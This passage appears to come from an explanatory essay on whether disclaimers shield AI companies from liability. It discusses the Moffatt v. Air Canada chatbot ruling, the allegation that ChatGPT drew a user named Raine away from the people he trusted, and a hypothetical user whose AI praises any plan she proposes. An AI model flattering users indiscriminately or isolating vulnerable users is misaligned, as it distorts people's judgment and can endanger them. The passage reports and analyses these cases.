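A warning protects a company much less against a claim of defective design than against a claim of failure to warn. US courts often treat the two claims separately, so a company can win on one and lose on the other. Fine print also doesn't make up for a false headline claim. If a company advertises an assistant as reliable and adds in small type that it makes mistakes, users will probably believe the advertisement, and the small type shows that the company knew about the mistakes. In Moffatt's case, a link to the correct page didn't protect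 Air Canada. The airline also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether well-written terms would have protected it.

Raine's case is harder because ChatGPT's referrals were much more specific than a general disclaimer. Over many conversations, ChatGPT could have told him more than 100 times to talk to people he trusted, as OpenAI says, and also drawn him away from them, as his family alleges. The number of referrals doesn't show which influenced him more.

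Disclaimers work best when they are specific and appear when the user is about to rely on the answer. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under every answer, so it gives Dana no particular reason to doubt the praise for her dog-walking plan. A line above the praise such as "This is encouragement, and I would say it about any plan" would keep her estimate at the correct 30%, but she would enjoy the praise less.
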